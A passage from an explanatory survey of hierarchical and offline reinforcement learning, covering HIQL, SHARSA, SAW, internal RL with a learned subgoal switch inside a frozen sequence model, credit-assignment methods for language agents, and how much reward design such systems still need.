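HIQL performs better in the mazes when it has exact readings and in the object tasks when it has images. Otherwise it performs worse or roughly the same. Hierarchy alone can't explain this pattern, since HIQL has the same two levels in every column.

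Contrastive reinforcement learning, a flat method, did best in the image-based mazes. It learns from whole recorded futures instead of passing values back one step at a time. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) reports that HIQL's value function failed to converge in the image-based giant maze. A manager can work with noisy values, but only if they are still related to the true ones. No method in *OGBench* succeeded more than 1% of the time when the walker was a humanoid and the only input was camera images.

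HIQL's poor result with one cube may partly reflect its settings. Zhou and Kao found that methods with this kind of value function are very sensitive to their settings on that task. Their own method went from 32% to 72% when they changed two settings.

HIQL can also overestimate values when outcomes depend on luck. If the −10 and −20 in the earlier example came from luck rather than choice, an estimate of −11 is far too optimistic. Some of the mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. With teleporters, HIQL's success rate in the large ant maze fell from 91% to 42%, while contrastive reinforcement learning's fell from 83% to 53%.

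### Why more data stopped helping

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) then asked, in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, whether flat methods fail simply because they have too little data. In three of their four very hard tasks, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes or solve a light-switching puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps. To focus on long sequences of decisions, they used exact state readings instead of images and left out test goals that differed too much from the data.

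Four flat methods often levelled off far below 100% success, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes, even with a billion steps. The data was probably not at fault, because the methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons on recordings made by the same scripts. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, and neither did longer training or several other changes to the algorithm.

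Park and colleagues blame the horizon, which they divide into two parts. The value horizon is the number of updates through which information about the target must pass, with errors building up along the way. If every update added a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate 4,096 steps from the target would be off by about 41. An *n*-step return reduces this by adding up *n* recorded rewards before using an estimate:

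r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s_{t+n})

With n = 64, the same information passes through only 64 updates, and the accumulated bias is 0.64.

They tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The training data covered every state, so exploration did not affect the results. As the lock got longer, an agent with one-step updates got worse faster than one with 64-step updates. Both agents fitted their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

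The policy horizon concerns the choice of actions. Even with perfect values, a flat policy needs a single network to choose the right action for every combination of state and distant target. In a maze, that action depends on the whole layout. A manager and worker divide this task into two simpler problems.

Park and colleagues built a method called SHARSA to shorten both horizons. It works as follows:

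1. The manager learns to imitate the recordings and suggests 32 states that the agent might reach *n* steps later.
2. A value function trained with *n*-step returns picks the most promising one.
3. The worker imitates recorded actions that led to such a state.

The table shows success rates for eight cubes with a billion recorded steps and for the 20-button puzzle with 100 million. All the figures come from one fifth of the way through training:

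| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent, one-step updates | Neither horizon | 0% | 19% |
| Flat agent, *n*-step returns | Value horizon | 0% | 19% |
| Hierarchical imitation, no value function | Policy horizon | 20% | 3% |
| HIQL | Policy horizon | 1% | 6% |
| SHARSA | Both | 20% | 91% |

By the end of training, *n*-step returns had substantially improved the flat agent on many of the tasks. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the two flat agents are otherwise identical. But no flat method made progress with eight cubes, and only SHARSA and a variant of it had meaningful success on all four tasks. HIQL still learns values one step at a time, which may explain some of its trouble, though it also differs from SHARSA in other ways.

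SHARSA made less progress on the cube task than its 20% average suggests. Nearly all of that average came from one of the five test goals, which it reached 93% of the time. It had already scored 18% with 10 million recorded steps, so a hundred times as much data added almost nothing at that stage of training. Hierarchical imitation did equally well, so SHARSA's value function didn't seem to help there either.

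### Flat policies that learn from nearby goals

Zhou and Kao tried to get the benefits of HIQL without a manager. They first tested Park and colleagues' explanation by training a flat policy and scoring each action by its progress towards the manager's subgoal, which gave the policy the same clearer value differences as HIQL's worker. In the large ant maze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for a version of HIQL without subgoal codes. The clearer value differences therefore closed only about half of the gap between the ordinary flat policy and HIQL.

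Zhou and Kao think the rest comes from training HIQL's worker only on nearby goals. The recordings contain many good examples of reaching nearby goals but few of reaching distant ones, because a robot wandering through a maze usually takes a fairly direct route to wherever it will be 25 steps later, but seldom to wherever it will be 500 steps later.

Their method, SAW, trains a worker in the same way, then uses it to train a flat policy. For a given state and distant target, SAW takes the state *k* steps later in the recording and computes which action the worker would take to reach it. The flat policy learns to take that action too, with more weight if the later state is closer to the target. After training, the flat policy acts alone. Because the subgoals come from the recordings, no network has to learn to generate them.

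On 20 OGBench datasets, SAW usually matched or beat HIQL. It succeeded in 73% of attempts in the giant ant maze, compared with 65% for HIQL, and in 35% in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 12%. With image observations, the two were nearly equal on the object tasks, but SAW reached 82% in the large ant maze, compared with HIQL's 53%. In the giant image-based maze, SAW reached 10%, compared with 47% for contrastive reinforcement learning, and neither its value function nor HIQL's converged there.

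These results are good evidence that an agent doesn't need a manager once it has finished training. They are weaker evidence against hierarchy in general, because SAW still learns from a worker and from subgoals *k* steps ahead. Zhou and Kao did not compare SAW with SHARSA or test it on the eight-cube task, where flat policies had failed completely.

### Planning with stretches of recorded action

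An agent can also shorten the horizon by planning over groups of actions. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings into stretches of *L* actions and trains a network to represent each stretch as a short list of codes. The first code gives a rough approximation, the second describes the remaining error, and so on. As with Director's codes, even a short list allows a very large number of combinations.

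A second network predicts which codes are likely to follow, given recent observations and actions. To choose an action, the agent searches through possible sequences of codes and estimates the return from each. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

The search averages the returns of several possible outcomes for each choice, so a lucky recording is less likely to mislead it than to mislead HIQL. The recent history also helps it detect hidden conditions, such as an unseen force pushing on a robot. Luo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat strong alternatives on simulated walking and hand-control tasks, including some with random disturbances. But it plans to maximize reward rather than to reach a target state, so its recordings must include rewards, which somebody has to define.

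### What people supply instead of a reward

Much of the work of designing a reward is replaced by the work of recording data. For its ant mazes, *OGBench* first used reinforcement learning to train a policy to walk in any direction, then recorded it as a script sent it to random places. HIQL could therefore learn to walk from the recordings instead of by trial and error, but a reward for walking had already been used to train the policy that produced them.

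The quality of the recordings matters as well as their coverage. In the large ant maze, HIQL succeeded 91% of the time when it learned from long journeys between random places. It succeeded 67% of the time when it learned from trips of at most four maze cells, which it had to join together. Its success rate was only 4% with recordings of a robot that changed direction at random every ten steps and moved very noisily, even though they covered the maze well. SHARSA also depends on quality, because *n*-step returns rely on each short stretch of recording being close to the best way of getting where it went. If the arm wasted 30 of 50 steps, the value function would count the wasted steps as necessary.

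Somebody must also provide the target. In most of these tests the target is a full state, so it can include irrelevant details, such as the position of the arm after it has put down a cube. Bagaria and colleagues object to recreating whole scenes for this reason. As in Ant Maze, a person decided which details mattered. *OGBench* has a separate rule for judging success in each task, and in the horizon experiments the researchers gave the agents only the relevant part of the target, such as the positions of the cubes or the humanoid's map coordinates.

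The designer also chooses the interval. Park and colleagues used 50 steps for the cubes and the humanoid and 25 for the puzzles. The planner with codes also has a fixed *L*.

Researchers may reintroduce a reward for each task when they use the same recordings to train an agent for a single goal. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses versions of the OGBench tasks that fix the goal in advance and assign what it calls a semi-sparse reward to every recorded step.

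## Internal RL: subgoals found inside a pretrained sequence model

HIQL sets its subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead, chosen by the designer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that learns from recordings both the subgoals and when to move from one to the next. It finds the subgoals inside a neural network that has learned to predict what experts will do. It then uses reinforcement learning to combine them into longer tasks, a step the researchers call internal RL.

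The idea is meant for language models, which developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text and then improve with reinforcement learning. During this later training, a model explores by varying one token at a time, which is inefficient for the same reason that a flat agent's random actions are.

### Experts with hidden goals

Kobayashi and colleagues adapted the Pin Pad task that Hafner and colleagues had used to test Director. In their grid world, the agent has to step on coloured cells in a certain order. The grid is 7 by 7, with four walls and eight colours, and the layout changes every episode. In a second version, a simulated ant with eight motors does the same on a 4 by 4 grid with four colours. The agent receives the positions of the cells and walls directly, not as camera images, and its input doesn't specify the order. It gets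 a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode.

The agent starts with recordings of experts completing shorter sequences. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, each grid-world recording contains a sequence of three subgoals from a set of four: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. The test requires six in a row: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3. The recordings contain none of these changes of subgoal. For example, the experts sometimes go from 0-1 to 4-5 or 6-7, but never to 2-3. The ant's recordings also lack the changes needed for its test, which is to visit colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order. An agent that imitates the recordings will therefore rarely complete either test, however well it can move.

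The base model receives the observations so far and learns to predict the expert's next action and the next observation. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

Knowing an expert's current subgoal helps predict its next move. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the model represented the subgoal by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. The probes read the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers to which each layer adds its output. In the grid world, they identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable because an expert's first few steps may fit several subgoals, and the probes became more accurate as the expert went on.

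A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tried changing the residual stream. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U and used it to adjust the stream *e* at every step:

e ← e + Ue

This stage used the true subgoal labels. When the researchers switched on the right matrices in the right order, the base model completed the new, longer sequences with a high success rate, without retraining. The adjustment worked best when applied in the middle of the network.

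### A learned switch

Training a matrix for each labelled subgoal still leaves a person to specify the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore added a second network, the metacontroller, that learns to steer the base model without labels. At each step of a recording, it does the following:

1. An encoder proposes a code z̃_t, a list of eight numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. The encoder sets the mean and variance.
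2. A switch outputs a number β_t between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller combines the proposal with the previous code, z_{t−1}.
4. A decoder turns the result, z_t, into a matrix U, which adjusts the residual stream as before.

The formula for the third step is

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

If β_t is 0, the old code stays unchanged. At 1 the proposal replaces it, and values in between blend the two. For example, if an entry in the old code is 2, the proposal is −1 and β_t is 0.1, the new entry is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7. After training, β_t stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped close to 1 when the subgoal changed.

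During this training, the encoder receives the whole recording, including what happens later, because an expert heading for a red cell may take the same first steps as one heading for a green cell. The switch uses only the past, so it can also work when the agent is acting.

An encoder with access to the future could simply pass on every upcoming action, which would be useless as a subgoal. The training loss discourages this:

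loss = −ln p(expert's actions) + α × KL(distribution of proposals ‖ standard normal distribution)

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the encoder for the information in its proposals, and is zero when the proposals are pure noise. While the switch is at 0, the proposals don't affect the predictions, so the encoder can leave them as noise and incur no penalty. Signaling a destination once and holding it therefore incurs little penalty. This discourages frequent switching, as the deliberation cost does in the option-critic, but without a separate penalty for switching. However, α is another weight to tune. Kobayashi and colleagues tried seven values and kept the one that later gave the best reinforcement learning results.

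In the examples the researchers show, the switches match the true changes of subgoal almost perfectly. The codes also carry over to new situations, though less reliably. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then imposed them partway through other episodes with different layouts. This raised the ant's success rate at reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. Its success rate at going from colour 0 to colour 1, which never happens in the recordings, rose from 10% to 24%.

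### Why the base model has to stay frozen

The base model's weights stay fixed while the metacontroller trains. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two networks together instead, the system still learned to predict the experts' actions, but for most values of α the switch came on only once, at the start, so one code covered the whole recording. By contrast, the option-critic's options tend to shrink to single steps.

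A likely reason is that a frozen model limits what one code can do. The model already represents separate subgoals, so a small adjustment can select one of them, but no simple adjustment makes it carry out three in a particular order. So the metacontroller has to send a new code each time the subgoal changes. A base model that is still training can learn to carry out the whole sequence from a single code.

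The researchers also varied α and compared how much information the codes carried with how well the system predicted actions. With a frozen model, the prediction error fell sharply once the codes carried enough information to signal each change of subgoal, so a wide range of α values led to the right switching pattern. Joint training produced no such drop. For this analysis, the researchers used one randomly chosen base model per environment and judged by inspection whether the switches matched the subgoals. But later tests with ten base models also favoured freezing.

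### Reinforcement learning on codes

The encoder depends on future steps, which aren't available when the agent attempts the test task, so a small new policy replaces it and learns from the task reward. This policy chooses a code, and the base model picks actions under that code until the switch exceeds a threshold. The policy then chooses another code. Everything except this policy stays frozen.

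The policy acts as the manager and the base model as the worker. Unlike the workers in HIRO and Director, the base model gets no goal reward, because it has already learned its skills by imitation. If the switch works as intended, the manager makes about six decisions in a grid-world episode of up to 100 steps, and about four in an ant episode of up to 500.

If each code reliably selected one of the four subgoals in the grid world, a manager choosing at random would get all six choices right an average of once in 4⁶ = 4,096 tries. Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal RL with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further by rewarding its individual actions. At the start, fine-tuning succeeded in only about one in a million episodes.

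Internal RL learned to complete the test sequences at a high rate in both environments. The researchers report the median of 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten base models. Four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- ordinary fine-tuning;
- CompILE, an earlier method that divides unlabelled recordings into segments, which they adapted to these tasks;
- internal RL with a metacontroller and base model trained together;
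- internal RL with β fixed at 1, so that the manager chose a new code at every step.

The most informative version is the one with β fixed at 1, which also had a high success rate at the start but did not improve. Since it was already finding the reward, its main problem must have been credit assignment. Nachum and colleagues had traced most of HIRO's advantage to exploration, but here the shorter chain of decisions was essential too. The shorter chain may have mattered more than usual because the learning algorithm had no value function and gave every decision in an episode the same credit.

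Credit assignment is much harder with individual actions than with codes because there are many more random choices, each of which adds noise to the estimate of what the agent should do more often. An ant episode involves 4,000 random choices with actions (eight torques at each of 500 steps) but only 32 with codes (four codes of eight numbers each). For the simple case of one code per episode, Kobayashi and colleagues derive that the noise grows with the number of steps when learning on actions, but not when learning on codes. The noise from learning on codes does grow with code length, so the method needs compact codes.

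### What the experiments took for granted

Kobayashi and colleagues urge care in interpreting such a large advantage because the experiments were so controlled. The test tasks consist entirely of subgoals that the experts had demonstrated, but in an order they had never used. This suits a method that recombines subgoals and is especially hard for one that starts by imitating whole sequences. The experiments didn't test tasks that need a subgoal missing from the recordings.

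The researchers also had to produce the experts. In the grid world, they calculated the shortest routes. For the ant, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, giving it the direction of the shortest path from each cell and a dense reward for moving that way. The reward engineering happened at an earlier stage, as it did for the walking policy behind the OGBench recordings. Even this expert completed the test sequence only 70% of the time. The published success rates for the ant are relative to the expert's, so 100% would mean completing about 70% of attempts.

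The base model could learn from experts that sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller found subgoals more easily in recordings without random moves. The researchers therefore removed the randomness from the metacontroller's training data, which would be difficult with recordings of people.

The models were also tiny. The layer sizes imply that the grid-world transformer has about 3 million weights, while even small language models have hundreds of millions. Larger models trained on human text may represent goals in an equally steerable form, but these experiments can't establish that.

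### One reward for a whole task

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing commands, such as web searches, and reading the results. Developers often train these agents with a single reward at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This avoids scoring the intermediate steps but has the usual problems of a sparse reward.

One of the most widely used training methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), on which Kobayashi and colleagues based their learning algorithm. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score:

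A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including any pointless searches, and every action in a failed attempt less likely, including any good ones. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing.

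In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why this gets worse in longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of success at the start, and a good search raises it to 90%. Later actions deserve little credit for a success that was already likely, but GRPO still compares the outcome with the original 25%. A learned value function can correct for this, but it takes time to train. In their experiments, GRPO was unstable, with sudden collapses in reward, while PPO, an older method with a value function, was stable but slower.

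### Credit in hindsight

Jiang and colleagues use successful attempts to work out which actions were probably useful. Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, adds a score for each action to GRPO's score for the whole attempt:

1. A pretrained network turns each action, together with the situation in which the agent took it, into a vector. Similar meanings get nearby vectors, so two wordings of the same search count as nearly the same action.
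2. The method compares the vectors from the agent's current attempts with those from successful attempts.
3. Actions that resemble those in successful attempts get higher scores, even if the attempt they belong to failed.
4. Training uses a weighted average of this score and the GRPO score.

Unlike Levy and colleagues, who swapped in a new goal, Jiang and colleagues keep the original one and change only how credit is divided.

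One version compares actions with recent successes, and the other uses a fixed set collected before training. The fixed set lets the agent learn even when all its current attempts fail. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 39.2% with the fixed set and 37.5% with recent successes, compared with 34.7% for GRPO and 34.6% for PPO. With 7 billion parameters, both versions reached about 44%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 40.5% for PPO. The extra calculation added less than 1% to training time.

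The method reduces noise but introduces some bias. For example, two searches with almost identical wording would get similar scores even if they differed in the one name that matters. The method also needs successes to learn from. The fixed set came from the starting model's own attempts, so at a success rate of one in a million, collecting even a few successes would take millions of attempts. Hindsight helps much more with credit assignment here than with finding the first reward.

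*RLiD* (2026) addresses a different source of noise, the text a language agent may write before giving a command. Only the command affects the agent's surroundings, so *RLiD* trains the probabilities of the available commands instead of the text around them. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the full training procedure reached 99.3% success, versus 86.6% for ordinary token-level training of the same model, and used less computing time. An agent can therefore get better credit assignment without a manager.

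### Subgoals written in words

Language agents can also write their own subgoals, such as "heat the object". At each turn, an agent called HiPER decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then chooses an action. It learns when to switch much as the option-critic learns when to end an option.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that by the end of training, on more than half of all turns, HiPER dropped a subgoal it had held for only one turn. Their remedy, STAC, penalizes decisions to switch subgoals too early or keep them too long. They weighted both penalties at 0.1 and used two and eight turns as guides to a suitable duration. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on ALFWorld and three on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

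These are the average success rates over three runs, using the best version of each agent, for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Method | Subgoals | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| GiGPO, which also compares individual steps | None | 59.1% | 51.3% |
| HiPER | Written by the model | 83.3% | 61.4% |
| STAC | Written by the model, with duration penalties | 91.4% | 69.3% |

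The size of STAC's advantage over HiPER is uncertain because there were only three runs. On ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 16 percentage points. The gain was larger with a different model of about a billion parameters, which rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. The penalties don't change the task reward, but people still have to choose the penalty weights and the durations. In internal RL, the switch learns from recordings and then stays frozen, so the task reward can't make it collapse.

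### Codes for language models

Other researchers have applied parts of internal RL's approach to language models. Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, train a model to choose among 32 codes, each of which adds a learned vector to the model's residual stream for four tokens. Accuracy was on average 6.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, across 24 combinations of models and question sets. Some codes came to specialize in particular parts of a problem, such as steps in adding long numbers.

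This work is closely related to internal RL but doesn't test it. Yu and colleagues choose codes by how well they help the model predict the training text, not by a task reward. They also train the base model and the codes together, which ruined the subgoals in the grid world. Their codes can't collapse into one that lasts for the whole text, because they fixed the length of each code at four tokens.

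*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a short list of codes instead of a full vocabulary. The model still chooses a code for every token, so it has fewer options at each step but the same number of steps. *LaDi-RL* (2026) instead generates a whole line of reasoning as vectors before turning it into text. It reports gains over token-level reinforcement learning of 9.4% on code and 5.7% on mathematics, but the reward arrives only after the vectors have become text, which creates a new credit-assignment problem. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods that replace tokens with learned codes have so far been validated only at moderate model sizes.

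Token-level training can also find new multi-step skills. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters first learned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the final answer, and the model learned to combine several simplifications into one operation, which it had practically never done before. On all 42 test circuits, it correctly applied the two combinations that training required. The model had no manager, separate codes or learned switch.

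## What the designer still has to specify

A hierarchy can learn one part of a specification while people still supply the rest. The table shows where each part came from in eight of the systems covered so far. The entries for HIRO and Director describe their main maze experiments.

| System | Task reward | Goal space | Worker's goal reward | When a subgoal ends | Exploration bonus | Data and pretrained parts |
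|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | Game score | Objects picked out by a detector | Reward for reaching the object | On arrival | None | Detector built for the game |
| FeUdal Networks | Game score | Learned directions | Cosine formula, plus the task reward | New subgoal every step, each covering 10 steps | None | None |
| Option-critic | Game score or reaching a goal | None, but people set the number of options | None | Learned, often with a charge for switching | None | None |
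| HIRO | Distance to the target | Position readings, with ranges set by hand | Distance formula | After 10 steps | None | None |
| Director | Touching the target | Learned codes | Max-cosine formula | After 8 steps | Autoencoder's error | None |
| Bagaria and colleagues' agent | Game score | Learned classifiers | Reward for a match | On a match or after 100 steps | Novelty estimate | Segmentation model |
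| HIQL | −1 per step until the agent reaches a given target | States or learned codes | None, since the worker imitates | Set a chosen number of steps ahead | None | Recordings |
| Internal RL | 1 for finishing the sequence | Learned codes | None, since the worker imitates | Learned switch | None | Recordings of experts |

### What disappeared and what moved

Specifying the goal space is the part of the designer's work that shrank most. h-DQN's designers had to decide that ladders and keys were worth reaching, and HIRO's designers had to decide that position mattered and velocity didn't. The designers of the later systems chose only the form of the goal space, such as the number of codes, and left its content to the agent. It isn't always obvious which group a system belongs to. Levy and colleagues described their subgoals as full states, but Hafner and colleagues count the same agent among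 those with goal spaces designed by hand for each task.

The designer still has to specify the task reward. Director learned without HIRO's distance reward or random practice targets, which saves the designer work because a contact sensor is easier to provide than a position system. But someone had to decide that the task was to touch the target. On the standard benchmarks, Director learned from rewards that other people had already written for each game and control task.

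The worker's goal reward and the exploration bonus became general settings. Hafner and colleagues list 13 settings for Director, only four of which exist because of the hierarchy: the subgoal interval, the two dimensions of the code, and the weight in the autoencoder's loss. Two more numbers weight the manager's rewards. Hafner and colleagues used the same values for all their tasks, from mazes to Atari games, and kept DreamerV2's settings for training the world model and the policies. By comparison, the quadruped's reward needed ten weights and a two-number schedule for one behaviour of one robot. This is the best evidence that Director saves specification work, though it would be stronger if Director had matched DreamerV2 without also giving the worker the task reward.

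Designers moved other work from the reward to the environment or the data. Hafner and colleagues coloured the maze walls, Bagaria and colleagues used a pretrained vision model, and the ant recordings for HIQL and internal RL came from robots already trained with other rewards.

Designers of flat agents also shift work outside the reward function. Besides the reward and the uneven terrain, Kumar and colleagues chose training ranges for friction, payload, centre of mass, motor strength and two gains in the motor controller. Payload, for example, varied from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. They also chose how often these values changed, and made the variations larger as training went on. None of this appears in the reward function, but it affects which gaits earn a high reward. Counting reward terms therefore underestimates the design work in these systems, with or without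 a hierarchy.

### Guiding the search and stating preferences

Some dense reward terms guide the search by helping the agent find behaviour that already earns a high task reward. Others encode preferences about how the agent acts, such as using little energy, moving smoothly or staying away from people. If removing a term would not change the behaviour of an agent that always finds the best policy, the term only guides the search.

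A robot might get a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, a bonus for approaching the door, and a penalty for using energy. If the designer defines the bonus as a difference of potentials, it leaves the best route unchanged and serves only as guidance. Subgoals could replace it, because a manager that sends the robot to the door does the same job. The energy penalty expresses a preference, since it may make a slower route better. Subgoals can't replace it, because the delivery reward doesn't determine how much a unit of energy is worth.

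By this test, the walking robot's reward contains almost no guidance. Its terms for forward speed and keeping straight define the task, and deleting any of the eight terms for how the robot walks could change which gait is best. The reward for forward speed is dense only because speed can be measured at every step.

A designer could make the same task sparse by rewarding the robot only when it has covered 10 metres. At 0.35 metres a second and 100 decisions a second, the reward would be about 2,900 decisions away, and a hierarchy that learned its own subgoals might then be very useful. But it would replace only the reward for forward speed, and the designer would still need the other eight terms to get the same gait. Hafner and colleagues cite the ten terms to show how much reward engineering even walking can take. They describe the burden fairly, but Director does not remove most of it.

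In one example from their own pictures of subgoals, a simulated humanoid had to walk. The manager's subgoal was an extended pose with open arms, and the worker responded with energetic forward jumps. The jumps moved the humanoid forward effectively, but Kumar and colleagues' reward would have penalized them for vertical motion, hard landings and probably mechanical work.

Adding those penalties to Director's task reward might not be enough, because in the standard version only the manager learns from that reward, and it doesn't control the motors directly. The manager could learn to request gentler poses, but two workers can reach the same pose with very different torques. Hafner and colleagues say that giving the worker the task reward lets it fill in details that the manager may be too coarse to specify. The worker would then learn from the penalties too, but the designer would have to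 weigh them against the goal reward as well as against each other.

Kumar and colleagues say that penalties on work and ground impact are critical for learning realistic gaits in simulation, and that a policy trained with these penalties and on uneven terrain walks on simple real floors without changes. So a designer who doesn't care about energy might still need an energy penalty, because without it the robot may learn a gait that works only in the simulator. The penalty is then a means to an end, like guidance, even though it changes which policy scores best.

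A more accurate simulator or training on the real robot, where a gait that relies on impossible physics would earn no reward, might make such a term unnecessary. Subgoals would not help much, because a manager and worker trained in a faulty simulator can exploit its faults together. The same penalties helped to produce a usable gait, but they also made it harder to learn to walk, and the robot stood still until Kumar and colleagues phased them in.

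Recordings can specify how an agent moves too, as they did for the humanoids trained on motion capture. The workers in HIQL and internal RL also imitate recordings, so they tend to move the way their demonstrators did. People express a preference in these systems by choosing whom to record. A flat agent that imitates the same recordings would get the same benefit, so the benefit comes from the data rather than the hierarchy.

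The claim that learned subgoals can replace only guidance therefore holds for this robot, although some apparent preferences actually compensate for flaws in the simulator. This also suggests that hierarchies should save the most work in mazes, games and assembly tasks, where success is easy to recognize and people care less about how the agent achieves it.

### What a fixed interval costs

A subgoal interval is easy to specify because it is one number, but it can make the agent persist with a choice that no longer makes sense. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) measures the loss from this kind of commitment.

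Liu and Jing distinguish two losses that arise when an agent must finish each subgoal before choosing another. Suppose a robot is heading for the left-hand door when it slips and ends up beside the right-hand one, which is now the quicker way out. If it still has to reach the left-hand door, it wastes time, which they call execution suboptimality. The other loss, policy suboptimality, comes from training, because a manager trained under this constraint may learn to avoid subgoals that would be excellent if it could abandon them halfway.

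In a small grid world with a reward of −1 per step, they calculated the expected return for each combination:

| How the manager was trained | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| To finish each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| To choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that commits to its choices in both training and use takes 12 steps on average. Letting it change them during use cuts the average to 11, and retraining the manager to allow for those changes cuts it to 8. The −14 result shows that the manager has to be trained on the schedule the agent will use, since the best manager for one schedule was the worst for the other.

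For a two-level hierarchy with fixed workers, Liu and Jing prove that letting the manager choose again at every step never lowers the expected return if its policy is already optimal for its original schedule. This can fail with more levels, because a middle level may be optimizing its own reward, and an interruption from above can make it worse at its task.

They then changed only how trained agents were used. Levy and colleagues' agent, which normally keeps each subgoal until it reaches it or runs out of time, chose a new one at every step. Its success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on a task called random AntReacher. On three other tasks it rose by only two or three percentage points, for example from 69.1% to 71.3% in an ant version of the four rooms, where the standard deviation across ten runs was about 6 points. Committing to a subgoal can therefore lower the success rate substantially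 or hardly at all, depending on the task.

Liu and Jing tested the option-critic in the original four-room grid with eight options and a one-in-three chance of a random move at each feasible step. An agent that committed to its options took 28.9 steps to reach the goal. The same agent took 23.4 when it could switch options at every step, and one trained for switching took 16.8. When the random event could instead move the agent to any free cell, these numbers rose to 131, 105 and 69. In a running task with eight options, retraining for switching raised the average return by 7%, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

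In the four rooms, agents generally learned worse when the interval was one step from the beginning, because committing to a subtask for a while helps the agent explore. Liu and Jing's better methods either collect experience with commitment while training the manager for switching, or change from commitment to switching partway through training. For the second method, the designer must choose when to make the change, which was at episode 500 in the four rooms.

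These subtasks ran until they were finished, while Director changes subgoals every eight steps, so the figures don't measure how much performance Director loses by using a fixed interval. In its maze, eight steps last 0.16 seconds, which leaves little time for anything unexpected to happen. A fixed interval should hurt performance more when eight steps take longer and the environment is less predictable.

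The exact interval may not need much tuning. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) trained a manager that picks one sentence of written advice at a time and a worker that acts on it. In a monster-fighting game, win rates were similar when the manager chose every 5 to 20 steps, slightly lower at 40 steps, and clearly lower when it chose at every step. The researchers also used each interval during training, so the every-step result agrees with Liu and Jing's. With three runs per setting and win rates around 30%, the test can't show small differences.

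### Subgoals from a language model

Instead of learning subgoals, an agent can get them from a language model that has read about keys, doors and mazes. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, use this to turn a sparse reward into a dense one for agents that learn from recordings. The method works as follows:

1. A person gives the language model a map of the maze, with the start and the goal marked, and asks for an ordered list of stages.
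2. The model assigns every free cell to one stage.
3. A program looks up the stage number *k* of each recorded state and calculates a potential from it.
4. The program adds the change in potential to each recorded reward.
5. An ordinary flat learner trains on the altered recordings.

For a U-shaped maze, the model gave three stages: along the top corridor, down the connecting passage, and back along the bottom to the goal. The potential is

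Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

where *t* is the current step and *T* is the time limit. Suppose the agent is in stage 1 at step 100 of 200, so Φ is −0.5. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Gu and colleagues used, a step that stays in stage 1 earns 0.996 × (−0.505) + 0.5, or about −0.003. A step into stage 2 earns 0.996 × (−0.2525) + 0.5, or about 0.25. The agent therefore pays a little for delay and gets a clear reward for progress.

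Gu and colleagues say that this preserves the best policy, citing the theory of potential-based shaping. As in the corridor example, that guarantee requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends. Here the potential is still negative at the goal, and more negative when an attempt times out in an early stage. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply, although the leftover amount usually favours what the designer wants.

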